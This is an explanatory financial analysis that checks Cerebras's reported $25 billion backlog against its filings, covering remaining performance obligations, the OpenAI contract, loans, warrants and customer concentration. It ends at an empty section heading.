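# Cerebras's $25 billion order backlog and the AI chip shortage of 2026

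## What Feldman said in July 2026, and what Cerebras sells

Cerebras Systems is a Californian company that designs processors for artificial intelligence (AI) and builds computers around them. It sells some computers outright and rents out access to others over the internet. In July 2026 Andrew Feldman, its co-founder and chief executive, said that the company had a $25 billion backlog of signed orders it had not yet delivered. That is about 49 times the $510 million in revenue that Cerebras (2026) reported for 2025 in the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock exchange. Feldman also said that the industry could not build data centres fast enough to meet demand.

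### The statement

Feldman was speaking on *All-In*, a podcast about technology and investing. The transcript in StationLM's *Open Source Wins, AGI Is Here, and Scorsese's AI Toolkit* (2026) is dated 10 July. In the episode notes, which VoiceRank reproduces, the producers thank the RAISE Summit, an AI conference, for hosting them in Paris.

Jason Calacanis, the host, said that the biggest buyers of computing were insatiable and had ordered chips from Cerebras before it finished making them. Feldman replied that these buyers were "trying to capture yesterday's demand". He said that demand was "way outstripping our ability to build data centers" and to fill them with hardware, "and so, you know, we have a $25 billion backlog". He added that Cerebras was "not alone in that", and named other companies that want more data centres, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud arm, AWS. Later,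 when Calacanis suggested that OpenAI might become a competitor in chips, Feldman said that with so much demand "there is no silicon that will go unused".

Feldman made two claims that need different evidence. The first is the size of Cerebras's order backlog, which should be possible to check against the company's accounts. The second is about the whole industry, and he put no figure on it. His list of names belongs with the second claim, because wanting a data centre does not mean ordering from Cerebras, and he did not say on the podcast who owed the $25 billion. Calacanis did not ask. He repeated the figure, moved on to whether heavy use of AI creates any value, and some minutes later called the backlog "$25 billion in demand", a looser term than signed orders.

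Second-hand accounts have added to what Feldman said. In the machine-generated summary in Video Highlight's *Open Source Wins, AGI Is Here, and Scorsese's AI Toolkit*, he likens the buildout to the Great Wall of China and the pyramids and calls it a mobilisation. In the transcript, Calacanis makes the Great Wall comparison and uses the phrases "the war effort" and "mobilization". Feldman adds only "since the pyramids" and does not make the wartime comparison on this recording.

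The figure was not new, either. On 26 May the venture capital podcast 20VC published an interview with Feldman, *Cerebras CEO on the Future of Data Centres, Token Costs and Memory* (2026). Podcast Digest's *Cerebras CEO Andrew Feldman on the Future of Data Centres* (2026) quotes him as saying "We have a $25 billion backlog". He was arguing that AI is not a bubble, and mentioned that the chip makers Nvidia and AMD had backlogs too. Feldman had therefore been citing the figure for at least six weeks when he repeated it in July, so the July remark announced no new order and was not fresh evidence of rising demand.

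### The company and its share sale

Cerebras was founded in April 2016 on the idea of leaving silicon wafers uncut. A chip factory usually prints many copies of a chip on a round wafer about the size of a dinner plate, then slices the wafer into separate chips. Cerebras keeps nearly the whole wafer as one processor, which it calls the wafer-scale engine. The current version measures 46,225 square millimetres, which Cerebras advertises as 58 times the size of Nvidia's B200, a leading example of the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most AI computing. But Nvidia puts two of those chips in each package it sells, so the wafer-scale engine is closer to 29 times the size of what customers buy.

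For years the company had few buyers for its chip. It delivered its first systems in 2020 and a second generation in 2022, but the founders admit in their letter to investors that "the market wasn't ready". Revenue was $24.6 million in 2022. After ChatGPT was released, it rose to $78.7 million in 2023, $290.3 million in 2024 and $510 million in 2025.

Cerebras was also slow to go public. Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems files for an estimated $2 billion IPO* (2026) reports that the company first filed for an IPO in September 2024, never set terms, and withdrew in October 2025. Sacra's *OpenAI's side chip* gives as background regulatory scrutiny and worry over how much revenue came from one customer, the Emirati AI company G42. Cerebras filed again on 17 April 2026, and Renaissance Capital expected it to raise up to $2 billion. By mid-May it was selling 30 million shares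 at $185 each, for $5.55 billion. The total later reached $6.4 billion, about what the sale would raise if the underwriters used their option to buy another 4.5 million shares. 20VC called it the largest semiconductor IPO in history and put the company's market value at $70 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that investors were watching Cerebras as a bellwether for spending on AI infrastructure.

Because of its IPO, Cerebras must publish accounts every quarter and is legally answerable for what it puts in them. Podcast remarks seldom get the same care, but readers can now compare Feldman's number with the accounts.

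### Selling machines and selling inference

AI computing consists of training, which creates a model by adjusting its internal numbers using large amounts of data, and inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. Cerebras's machines can do both, but the company's growth now comes from inference, which it sells in two ways.

Cerebras sells its machines outright or sells their use as a cloud service. Customers who buy the machines install them on their own premises, and Cerebras can typically count most of the price as revenue around the time of delivery. Governments, laboratories and firms with sensitive data tend to prefer buying because they keep control of the equipment. With the cloud service, Cerebras keeps the machines and has to find the building, secure the electricity and keep everything running. Cloud customers pay for the text their models process, for a week or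 a month of machine time, or for capacity reserved over a long period.

Cerebras's revenue has shifted quickly from hardware to cloud services. According to Sacra, the company sold only hardware in 2023, but by 2025 cloud revenue was $152 million, about 30% of the total. In August, Cerebras (2026) reported that cloud and other services brought in $126.0 million of its $180.1 million in revenue for the second quarter of 2026, or 70%. Hardware revenue fell to $54.1 million, from $70.3 million a year earlier.

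Supply therefore covers more than the chips and factories a hardware maker needs to fill its orders. A cloud operator also needs buildings, power and a great deal of money, most of which it must spend before the service earns anything. Cerebras warned investors in its prospectus that it was at an early stage in the cloud business and expected to need significant additional capital. In *Cerebras S-1 Teardown*, which discusses the April filing, Burke (2026) doubted whether the company could survive the change from hardware supplier to large cloud operator.

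Two weeks before Feldman spoke in Paris, Cerebras announced that its revenue had nearly doubled. Its shares still fell 10% because a shortage of data-centre space was squeezing its margins, Dina (2026) reported in *Cerebras stock falls as a building shortage bites*. When Feldman mentioned data centres before hardware, he was describing a problem that Cerebras shared with other companies.

### Why speed sells

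Cerebras offers speed that its rivals mostly do not, and the industry measures that speed in tokens per second. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, about three-quarters of an English word on average. The model produces its answer one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to read the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, from memory. How fast a single user gets an answer therefore depends heavily on how fast the memory can deliver the weights.

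Most AI processors keep the weights in separate memory chips beside the processor. Cerebras keeps them in SRAM, which is memory on the processor itself. SRAM is much faster to read, but it takes up a lot of silicon, so an ordinary chip has room for very little. Cerebras's wafer-sized chip holds 44 gigabytes, and the company links several machines for larger models.

The company says it runs GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, at 750 tokens, or roughly 560 words, per second. That is far faster than anyone reads, but the speed is useful because current models "reason" before they answer, writing long chains of intermediate steps that users mostly never see. If a programming task takes 30,000 tokens of reasoning, the model finishes in 40 seconds at 750 tokens per second. At 50 tokens per second it takes ten minutes, by which time the programmer may have moved on to other work. Customers can also use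 the speed to get better answers. In an interview at the same Paris conference, published in SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras Systems positions inference speed as the defining edge in AI infrastructure* (2026), Feldman gave the example of AlphaSense, a research service that uses the extra speed to search more documents for each answer.

In its prospectus, Cerebras claims answers "up to 15 times faster" than leading GPU systems on leading open-source models, while Feldman said "10, 15, 20, 30 times faster than GPUs" in the Paris interview. The prospectus figure deserves more trust because it comes with a benchmark and legal liability, though "up to" means it is a best case. There is little doubt that the machines are unusually fast. Chip analysts at SemiAnalysis put their speeds in the thousands of tokens per second, "literally off the chart" compared with the processors in SemiAnalysis's own benchmark.

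Whether buyers will keep paying extra for speed is less settled. According to the summary of a May interview in StationLM's *Why Cerebras CEO Andrew Feldman Built The World's Largest Computer Chip* (2026), Feldman believes speed commands premium prices. SemiAnalysis also finds this type of machine attractive as long as people will pay more for faster tokens. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift*, however, treats coding as a temporary use for such speed and expects lasting demand to come from situations where a person is waiting for a reply, especially with voice products and wearable devices. If that is right, some customers who signed multi-year orders in 2026 may value the speed less by the time Cerebras delivers it.

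### Why buyers count in megawatts

Small customers pay by the token, while the largest customers reserve data-centre capacity, measured in megawatts. OpenAI has agreed to take 750 megawatts. A megawatt is a million watts, and a data centre's capacity is the electrical power it can supply to its computers.

Power is a better measure of computing orders than the number of chips, which tells a buyer little when one Cerebras processor is dozens of times the size of a GPU and each generation outperforms the last. A building cannot easily get more power, because its grid connection and cooling limit how many machines it can run. In the interview behind Huxiu's *Cerebras完成史上最大半导体IPO CEO谈AI基础设施真实需求与供应链挑战* (2026), Feldman described AI as a business of turning electricity into intelligence, and said that orders had grown from megawatts to several gigawatts (a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts).

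Megawatts can mislead as a measure of output, though. Feldman expects chips to do much more work per watt within three or four years. The same 750 megawatts would then produce far more tokens than with 2026 hardware, so a contract that sets the amount of power does not by itself determine how much computing the customer receives.

### What a backlog is

"Backlog" has no single accounting definition, so each company decides whether to count only binding contracts or to include options that customers might never take up. The closest measure with formal rules is remaining performance obligations (RPO), the revenue from signed contracts that a company has not yet recognised because it still has to deliver the goods or services. Cerebras reported RPO of $25.4 billion at the end of June, which suggests that Feldman was rounding this figure.

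Cerebras's future revenue commitments had risen to $26.1 billion by mid-November, according to International Business Times' *Cerebras Stock Surges After Microsoft Deal* (2026). By then Microsoft, which Feldman had listed in July, had signed a cloud deal with Cerebras. Wheatley (2026), in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, attributed a 17% jump in the share price to that deal and to rising revenue.

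A backlog measures how much a supplier has left to deliver, not how fast it is delivering. If a customer signs for five years of cloud service at $1 billion a year, the supplier's backlog rises by $5 billion that day. A year later, $4 billion will remain even if the supplier has delivered on schedule every month and has capacity to spare. More would remain if the supplier had fallen far behind, but an outsider who sees only the total cannot tell whether it is large because deliveries are late or because contracts are long.

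Long contracts would produce the same $25 billion backlog without a shortage. The figure alone therefore isn't enough to justify Feldman's "and so", which implied that orders were piling up because demand was outrunning construction.

Whether the claim holds up depends on what the company's filings count towards the $25 billion, who owes the money, and on what terms those customers could cancel, delay or pay less. Cerebras also has to get enough wafers, turn them into working machines, and find buildings with the power to run them. It matters, too, how many years the orders will take to become revenue, and how much of that revenue will be left once Cerebras has paid for the data centres. If customers deliberately ordered years ahead, the schedules in their contracts, rather than a lack of supply, may be why Cerebras hasn't yet earned the $25 billion.

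## Checking the $25 billion against the company's filings

Cerebras's prospectus for its share sale, dated 13 May 2026, supports Feldman's figure. It reports remaining performance obligations of $24.6 billion at 31 December 2025 (Cerebras, 2026), which rounds to the $25 billion he gave on 20VC about two weeks later and again in July. The figure is in the revenue notes to the accounts, the first place to check when the head of any American company quotes a backlog. Searching for "remaining performance obligation" works better than searching for "backlog".

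Auditors examine the notes together with the accounts. KPMG, Cerebras's auditor, tested samples of the evidence behind the amounts and disclosures and signed its opinion on 31 March 2026. The audit gives reasonable assurance that Cerebras had contracts on this scale at the end of 2025. KPMG offered no opinion on whether the customers will be able to pay in 2030 or whether Cerebras will have the machines running by then.

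The OpenAI contract already makes up much of the $24.6 billion December total. Cerebras signed the contract in December 2025 but announced it in January, and Cerebras (2026) listed the deal, "valued at more than $20 billion", among its first-quarter highlights. Adding that $20 billion to the $24.6 billion would count it twice.

### What counts towards the figure

American companies calculate RPO under ASC 606, the US accounting standard for revenue from contracts with customers. A performance obligation is a promise to supply a particular good or service. The company works out the contract's total price, divides it among the promises, and records each share as revenue when it delivers. RPO is the sum of the shares it has yet to deliver across its contracts.

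A contract adds to RPO only if both sides have approved it and committed to it, and it sets out what each side will provide and how the customer will pay. It must also have a real effect on the company's future cash flows, and the company must consider it probable that it will collect the money. A letter of intent usually doesn't qualify because either side can still withdraw. A framework agreement that sets prices but no minimum purchase adds nothing to RPO until the customer places an order under it.

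Suppose a customer reserves computing for three years at $100 million a year, with an option to extend for two more years at the same price, and pays extra for any use above the reserved amount. The supplier's RPO on the day of signing is $300 million. It excludes the $200 million for the optional years until the customer extends, and any extra use until it happens. If the customer could leave after two years without a substantial penalty, the supplier could count only $200 million, because the customer would not be committed to the third year.

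Cerebras sells cloud computing both as reserved capacity and on a pay-as-you-go basis. Its dedicated-capacity contracts are generally "take-or-pay": customers pay for the capacity they reserved whether or not they use it, so RPO includes the committed price. Customers who pay for tokens as they use them haven't committed to future spending, so RPO excludes it. Cerebras also leaves out contracts of one year or less, as the standard allows. The $24.6 billion would therefore exclude a company that spends heavily with Cerebras every month but never signs a contract longer than a year.

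The largest amount left out of the $25 billion is OpenAI's option to buy another 1,250 megawatts, beyond the 750 it must buy. At the same price per megawatt, the option would be worth about $33 billion. Under the standard, Cerebras cannot count that money until OpenAI commits to the purchase. If backlog included the option, Feldman could have claimed nearly $58 billion.

When part of a price depends on future events, a company has to judge how much of it to count, and may include only as much as it probably won't have to reverse from revenue later. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Cerebras for certain data-centre costs, including rent and electricity. Cerebras counts these reimbursements for the first 250 megawatts but leaves them out for the other 500 because they are "highly susceptible to factors outside the Company's control". OpenAI's total bill should therefore exceed the amount in RPO,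 even if it never exercises its option.

The financial press often reports bookings and backlog alongside RPO. Bookings are the orders a company signs during a period, such as a quarter, whereas RPO is what remains undelivered on a particular day. RPO can fall despite record bookings if a company delivers orders faster than it signs them. Some companies publish a backlog figure that they define themselves. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia processors, reports a "revenue backlog" that consists of RPO plus other amounts it expects to earn under committed contracts, so comparing that figure with Cerebras's RPO would overstate CoreWeave's position relative to Cerebras's.

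Feldman's colleagues at Cerebras use the formal term, remaining performance obligations (RPO). According to Zhitong Finance's *Cerebras Systems (CBRS.US) Q2 Conference Call*, management described 2026 as a year of preparation for more than $25 billion in RPO.

### How the figure has changed

Cerebras reported remaining performance obligations (RPO) of $24.6 billion in its prospectus, $25.4 billion at 30 June and $26.1 billion in mid-November. The $26.1 billion is probably the figure for 30 September, because companies measure RPO at the end of a quarter and Cerebras was then reporting results for the quarter that ended on that date.

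The later figures have had less scrutiny than the December one. Cerebras published the June figure in a press release with unaudited accounts. Cerebras' *Form 8-K* (2026), the notice sent with the release to the US securities regulator, describes the release as "furnished" and not "filed". Furnishing it spares the company one kind of legal liability for misleading statements, though the general rules against fraud still apply. The company does file its quarterly report, Form 10-Q, so that is the better document to check.

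The change between two dates gives a rough idea of how much new business a company has signed. New contracts raise RPO, and revenue lowers it as the company delivers:

closing RPO = opening RPO + net new contracts − revenue recognised

Cerebras's remaining performance obligations (RPO) rose from $24.6 billion to $25.4 billion in the first half of 2026. The company recognised $373.5 million in revenue during the same six months, so it needed about $1.2 billion in net new contracts to offset that revenue and increase RPO by $0.8 billion.

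24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $210.8 million. If the $26.1 billion does refer to 30 September, net new contracts came to about $0.9 billion that quarter.

| Date | RPO | Revenue since previous date | Implied net new contracts | Audited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | $24.6 billion | | | Yes |
| 30 June 2026 | $25.4 billion | $373.5 million | About $1.2 billion | No |
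| 30 September 2026 (likely date) | $26.1 billion | $210.8 million | About $0.9 billion | No |

Rounding could move each of these estimates by $0.1 billion in either direction. They also assume that all the revenue came out of RPO, but some came from pay-as-you-go customers and contracts of a year or less, which RPO excludes. For example, Cerebras sold $164.7 million of hardware in the first half and may have delivered some of it within a year of the order. If none of the first-half revenue had come from RPO, net new contracts would have been $0.8 billion. The true figure for the half-year is probably between $0.8 billion and $1.2 billion.

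"Net new contracts" is also a residual, so it includes every other change in RPO. A cancellation would lower it. If Cerebras decided it could now estimate OpenAI's rent and power for more than the first 250 megawatts, RPO would rise even though no customer had ordered anything. A new customer warrant, which gives a customer the right to buy Cerebras shares at a set price, can reduce RPO without any loss of business, because accountants treat it as a discount on what the customer buys. For the same reason, the calculation uses reported revenue, which is after the discount, rather than the $401.2 million of core revenue that Cerebras also published for the half-year.

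Even at the low end of the range, Cerebras signed about twice as much new business in the first half as it recognised in revenue, which supports Feldman's account of strong demand. But about 95% of the June figure came from contracts signed by the end of 2025. Most of the backlog Feldman cited in July came from an agreement made the previous December.

### Whether Amazon and Microsoft are in it

In August management said that the $25.4 billion contained no orders from AWS or any other very large cloud company, even though Cerebras had already announced an agreement with AWS. MarketBeat's *Cerebras Systems Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) describes it on 23 June as a newly signed definitive agreement to put Cerebras machines in AWS data centres. A definitive agreement is final and binds both sides, but it doesn't necessarily commit the customer to a minimum purchase. An agreement that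 leaves AWS free to decide how much to order would add nothing to RPO.

If management's statement was right, none of the $25 billion came from Google, Microsoft or AWS, all of which Feldman named on the podcast. Any large orders they placed later would be in addition to that amount.

Microsoft had signed a cloud deal with Cerebras by mid-November. The $26.1 billion, measured at 30 September, could include that deal if it was signed by then, but not if it was signed in October or November, even if Cerebras announced it on the same day as the results. According to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026), Feldman told CNBC that revenue from the deal could begin in the first quarter of 2027. That date doesn't settle the question, because a contract enters RPO when the parties commit to it, often long before any revenue.

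Net new contracts from all customers came to about $0.9 billion in the third quarter, so Microsoft cannot have contributed more than that unless something else reduced RPO at the same time. The total alone does not show whether Microsoft contributed anything, so it would be wrong to treat the rise to $26.1 billion as the value of its deal.

### Why $25 billion in RPO is not $25 billion in the bank

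Customers have paid for very little of the $25.4 billion. When Cerebras bills a customer under a binding contract before delivering, it records the amount as deferred revenue, which is part of RPO. Deferred revenue was $418 million at the end of June, or 1.6% of the total. OpenAI had also lent Cerebras about $1 billion, which Cerebras may repay in computing instead of cash. Cerebras carried the loan at $918 million in its June accounts, and adding that amount brings the share to only about 5%. Cerebras has yet to collect the rest, and RPO is not reduced for the risk that a customer runs out of money. When a company signs a contract, it judges whether it will probably be paid, and then counts the full price unless circumstances change significantly.

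Cerebras can also receive cash without adding to its RPO. At the end of June it held $242.7 million in customer deposits, which include advance payments for machines and services that customers expect to buy but haven't yet ordered. A customer that never sends a purchase order can ask for the unspent part of its deposit back.

RPO measures what customers will pay, not the profit left after Cerebras pays for wafers, buildings and other costs. The difference is especially large for pass-through payments, which make up some of the $25.4 billion, because Cerebras hands nearly all of that money on to someone else. In the second quarter, Cerebras took in $14.5 million of pass-through revenue and spent $14.1 million on the related costs, leaving about three cents of gross profit per dollar.

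The total also counts a dollar due in 2031 the same as a dollar due next month, so ASC 606 requires companies to disclose when they expect to recognise the revenue. In the prospectus, Cerebras expected to recognise about $3.7 billion (15%) of the $24.6 billion in 2026 and 2027, about $10.6 billion (43%) in 2028 and 2029, and the remaining balance, about $10.3 billion, from 2030 onwards.

Much of the delay comes from the type of contract. Cerebras expects to switch on OpenAI's 750 megawatts in stages between 2026 and 2028, and each stage runs for three or four years. If a stage starts on time in January 2028 and runs for four years, Cerebras will still be earning revenue from it in December 2031. So even if every building had been ready on the day Feldman spoke, Cerebras would have waited years to record most of the $24.6 billion as revenue.

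The schedule does not disprove his claim, however. OpenAI might have wanted all 750 megawatts in 2026 and accepted capacity that would start in stages over three years because nobody could build faster. In that case, the schedule would already reflect the shortage. Cerebras also warned that the timing could change "at the customer's request or otherwise", which covers both a customer that wants to wait and a supplier that is running late. We would need the promised and actual start dates for each stage to tell these apart, and RPO includes neither.

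## Who placed the orders, and what could undo them

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, placed about four-fifths of the orders. That share comes from dividing the value Cerebras gives for OpenAI's contract by its RPO at the end of 2025:

$20 billion ÷ $24.6 billion ≈ 81%

OpenAI's true share of the backlog could be higher, because its contract is worth "more than" $20 billion, or lower, because its customer warrant reduces remaining performance obligations (RPO). MicroVentures, an investment platform, describes OpenAI's part only as "a significant portion". All other customers together account for roughly $4.6 billion, so the backlog depends mostly on the OpenAI contract.

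### How OpenAI came to sign

OpenAI reportedly considered Cerebras's chips as early as 2017, shortly after Sam Altman, now its chief executive, first invested in the chip maker, but no deal followed (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The two companies began talking again in August 2025, according to The American Bazaar, after Cerebras showed that OpenAI's open models, which anyone can download, ran more efficiently on its machines than on GPUs. They signed a term sheet just before Thanksgiving and the full contract in late December. The Information dates OpenAI's decision to Christmas Eve, the day news broke that Nvidia would spend billions on Groq, another start-up with fast inference chips.

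OpenAI gave speed as its reason for buying. It expects people to use its products more, and for more valuable work, when answers arrive in real time.

OpenAI and Cerebras announced their deal in January without giving a price. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* cited people who put the price at more than $10 billion. Gardizy and Pau, reporters at The Information, later reported that it was more than $20 billion, and Cerebras confirmed that figure when it filed for its IPO in April.

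The first press estimate of OpenAI's order was probably too low, and OpenAI probably didn't double the order afterwards. The January reports already gave the capacity as 750 megawatts, and Cerebras's accounts show $24.6 billion of signed business at 31 December, two weeks before the announcement. If OpenAI's part had been only $10 billion, other customers would have had to commit more than $14 billion, or 28 times Cerebras's 2025 revenue.

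### What OpenAI has to pay for

OpenAI must buy the full 750 megawatts, and Cerebras must deliver them. The contract is take-or-pay, so OpenAI pays for all the capacity Cerebras delivers, even if it leaves some idle. But the fee for each stage starts only once Cerebras has delivered it. If Cerebras opens a 50-megawatt site a year late, OpenAI pays no fee for that site during the delay.

Cerebras is to install 250 megawatts a year from 2026 to 2028, according to Claw Times, an anonymous news site. That fits the prospectus, which refers to an "initial 250 MW". Each stage runs for three or four years once installed, so OpenAI will still be paying after 2030, although Gardizy and Pau describe the $20 billion as spending over three years.

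The price is about $26.7 million per megawatt, or between $6.7 million and $8.9 million per megawatt per year, depending on whether a stage lasts four years or three. OpenAI can extend any stage to up to five years. That right helps OpenAI more than Cerebras, because OpenAI can keep the machines if computing is scarce when a stage ends. If computing has become cheap, OpenAI can let the stage lapse and leave Cerebras to find another customer.

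### The loan and the shares

In January 2026 OpenAI lent Cerebras about $1 billion to speed up its engineering, manufacturing and data-centre expansion. The loan carries 6% interest and is due by the end of 2032. Cerebras must repay it in equal instalments over three years, starting after it has delivered all of the first 250 megawatts. OpenAI waives the interest on whatever Cerebras repays in computing or hardware. The loan therefore works much like a deposit of about 5% on the order.

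OpenAI also received a warrant to buy up to 33,445,026 Cerebras shares at $0.00001 each, or about $334 for all of them. The shares carry no votes. If OpenAI bought them all, it would own about 13% of the company, going by the number of shares outstanding just after the IPO. OpenAI can buy shares only once they vest, which happens in three ways:

| What makes the shares vest | Shares | Value at the IPO price of $185 |
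|---|---|---|
| Cerebras receives the loan (January 2026) | 4,459,337 | $825 million |
| Cerebras's market value passes $40 billion, or OpenAI makes certain payments | 5,574,171 | $1,031 million |
| Delivery dates for computing capacity, up to 2,000 megawatts | 23,411,518 | $4,331 million |
| Total | 33,445,026 | $6,187 million |

The $40 billion test uses the average share price over 30 days, and OpenAI can pass it without buying any computing. At the IPO price of $185, Cerebras's shares were worth $39.8 billion, so the price had to average only slightly more than that for the shares tied to this test to vest. To get every share in the last group, OpenAI would have to take up its option on another 1,250 megawatts as well as the 750 it has already ordered.

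### If Cerebras delivers late

The contract sets dates by which Cerebras must deliver each stage, the number of data centres it must use and a minimum capacity for each campus. If Cerebras misses the dates, or its service falls far enough below the agreed standard, OpenAI can terminate part or all of the agreement. Cerebras warns investors that a landlord's delay may not excuse its own, and that penalties it collects from landlords may not cover what it owes its customers. The risk section of the prospectus does not specify how late a stage has to be before OpenAI can terminate.

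Termination would hurt Cerebras mainly by removing most of its backlog, but it could also require the company to repay the balance of the loan immediately, with interest, unless OpenAI had itself broken the contract. Cerebras could probably afford the repayment, since it had $3.3 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of March and raised another $6.4 billion in its IPO.

If Cerebras delivered late while OpenAI was still short of computing, OpenAI would be more likely to accept compensation and a new date than to cancel, because cancelling would mean joining the queue for another supplier's machines. But if OpenAI had spare capacity by then, or a cheaper chip, it could use the missed deadline to get out of a contract it no longer wanted. The $20 billion is therefore least secure if demand for computing weakens, which is also when Cerebras would most need it.

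If demand is outrunning construction, as Feldman claims, OpenAI probably does want all its capacity, but Cerebras is also more likely to miss its dates. In January, Feldman told reporters that Cerebras had more than enough capacity for OpenAI's needs, according to SiliconANGLE. OpenAI's order made up most of the backlog in both January and July, so either conditions worsened in those six months or the January assurance was too strong. SemiAnalysis estimates that by 2028 Cerebras will have to ship about ten times as many servers as it has shipped to date.

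### Whether OpenAI can pay

If the contract is worth $20 billion, OpenAI will pay between $5 billion and $6.7 billion a year in fees once all 750 megawatts are running, plus rent and electricity costs.

OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). Cerebras's fees would take 10% to 13% of that. The bill is harder to manage because OpenAI is not profitable. In the third quarter, it spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) puts revenue for that quarter at $10 billion, almost three times the figure a year earlier, and the adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion.

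At that rate OpenAI would lose more than $40 billion a year, and it would need investors or lenders to cover the gap before it could pay Cerebras or anyone else. Fortune also reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue had barely changed in two months, although the company describes itself as "rapidly growing". Two flat months are weak evidence of how OpenAI will be doing in 2029, when the Cerebras bill should be near its peak, but they matter to the investors it relies on in the meantime, because rapid growth is the main argument for funding losses of this size.

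If OpenAI stopped paying, Cerebras could try to rent the machines to someone else, which might be easy in a shortage. But if OpenAI could no longer raise money, investors would probably have turned against AI spending in general, and other buyers would be cutting back too. Cerebras would still owe rent on the data centres, because its leases generally run longer than its customer contracts and are hard to end early.

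The Decoder reports that OpenAI is also developing its own chip with Broadcom and has signed a deal with AMD. Neither cancels the Cerebras order. Under the take-or-pay terms, OpenAI must pay for the Cerebras machines whether or not it uses them, so it saves nothing by moving work elsewhere. A good chip of its own would matter more when OpenAI decides whether to extend a stage or buy the optional 1,250 megawatts. OpenAI calls its approach to computing a "resilient portfolio", so it evidently never planned to depend on Cerebras alone.

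### Whether the loan and the shares inflate the order

OpenAI lent money to Cerebras and stood to own part of the company, which gave it reasons to place its $20 billion order besides wanting the product. A contract that size from the best-known company in AI was likely to make Cerebras more valuable. The shares OpenAI earned just by making the loan were worth about $400 million at the roughly $89 a share that investors paid in January, and twice as much by the IPO. Critics can fairly object that OpenAI's order is weaker evidence of demand than the same order from a customer with no stake in Cerebras.

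The loan in this deal goes from OpenAI to Cerebras, so Cerebras is not lending OpenAI the money for its purchases. The usual worry about such deals is that a supplier lends customers the money to buy its products and loses the sales if they can't repay. The shares are closer to that worry, because OpenAI could sell them and use the proceeds to pay its bills.

The shares OpenAI could earn are worth too little to justify its order if it didn't want the computing. To earn all of them, it would have to buy 2,000 megawatts, which would cost about $53 billion at the current price. The shares would be worth $6.2 billion at the IPO price.

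The shares effectively give OpenAI a discount. The prospectus does not give the number of shares for each delivery date, but if they vest in proportion to capacity, OpenAI would earn about 18.8 million shares for the 750 megawatts it has committed to buy. At the IPO price those are worth $3.5 billion, or about 17% of $20 billion, and more if the share price rises. OpenAI's order is therefore good evidence that it wants 750 megawatts, but weaker evidence that it would pay the full listed price.

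### The customers in Abu Dhabi

Before OpenAI, Cerebras depended on two organisations in Abu Dhabi, G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). G42 is a technology group with businesses in energy, finance, health care and cloud computing.

| Customer | Share of 2024 revenue | Share of 2025 revenue | Approximate 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 85% | 24% | $122 million |
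| MBZUAI | Not listed separately | 62% | $316 million |
| All others | Up to 15%, with MBZUAI | 14% | $71 million |

Cerebras still depended on two Abu Dhabi customers, G42 and MBZUAI, for 86% of its revenue in 2025. Accounting rules treat them as related parties, meaning that one can influence the other or the same people can influence both. The largest customer's share of revenue fell from 85% to 62% that year, but most of the change was a shift from one of these customers to the other.

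Cerebras had taken money from G42 and issued it shares before doing the same with OpenAI. G42 was an investor in Cerebras, and both Abu Dhabi customers paid large sums in advance for machines. Customer deposits rose by $640.3 million in 2024, which is why Cerebras took in $452 million of cash from its operations that year despite an operating loss. Deposits fell by $285.9 million the following year as Cerebras delivered equipment that customers had already paid for. In December 2025 and April 2026, Cerebras also gave G42 warrants to buy 3.5 million shares at one cent each. G42 has bought all of those shares, which were worth $650 million at the IPO price, more than five times what G42 spent with Cerebras in 2025.

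The connection also affected Cerebras's reported profit. The company showed net income of $237.8 million for 2025, but it would have made a loss without a one-off gain of $363.3 million from ending an obligation to sell shares. Burke traces that gain to G42.

G42 and MBZUAI probably account for a good part of the $4.6 billion of the backlog that does not come from OpenAI, since Cerebras expects both to buy substantial amounts of cloud capacity. Their orders carry a political risk that OpenAI's order mostly avoids, because Cerebras needs an American export licence, or an exemption, to ship its machines abroad. A change of policy in Washington could stop a delivery even if both the buyer and Cerebras still wanted it.

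### Amazon and Microsoft

The definitive agreement between AWS and Cerebras grew out of a term sheet they signed in March 2026. AWS will be the first very large cloud company to put Cerebras machines in its own data centres. The term sheet included a binding multi-year lease, but management reported no AWS orders in the $25.4 billion total. Cerebras may have left the lease out because income from leasing out equipment can fall under a different accounting standard from the one that governs RPO.

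Beyond that first lease, Cerebras seems to have promised more than AWS has. The term sheet's minimum capacity provision was binding, but Cerebras describes it as one of several protections "in favor of AWS" and refers to "our minimum capacity commitments to AWS". Cerebras apparently has to keep capacity available for AWS, which can decide later how much to buy.

AWS also received a warrant to buy up to 2,696,678 Cerebras shares at $100 each. Most of those shares vest only if AWS buys far more than the first lease covers. At the IPO price, AWS would gain about $229 million from the whole warrant, too little to sway a company of Amazon's size. AWS is due to offer Cerebras's machines through Bedrock, its service for running AI models, in the first quarter of 2027, according to Zhitong Finance. Until then, it will be hard to tell how much AWS's customers want them.

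A large order under Microsoft's November cloud deal would be valuable evidence of demand, because it would come from a second major buyer that has to satisfy its own customers. Cerebras will have signed the contract by 31 December, so the RPO figure for that date will give a first indication of the order's size. A jump of several billion dollars would be hard to explain without Microsoft, while a small rise would suggest that Microsoft made either a modest commitment or one that depends on how much it uses.

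OpenAI's contract, however, bars Cerebras from supplying certain products and services to some of OpenAI's competitors. The risk section of the prospectus does not name these competitors. The AWS and Microsoft deals show that Cerebras can still sell to large cloud companies. But OpenAI's direct rivals are among the most obvious buyers of very fast inference, and any covered by the ban cannot help Cerebras reduce its dependence on OpenAI.

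### Whether OpenAI's share will fall

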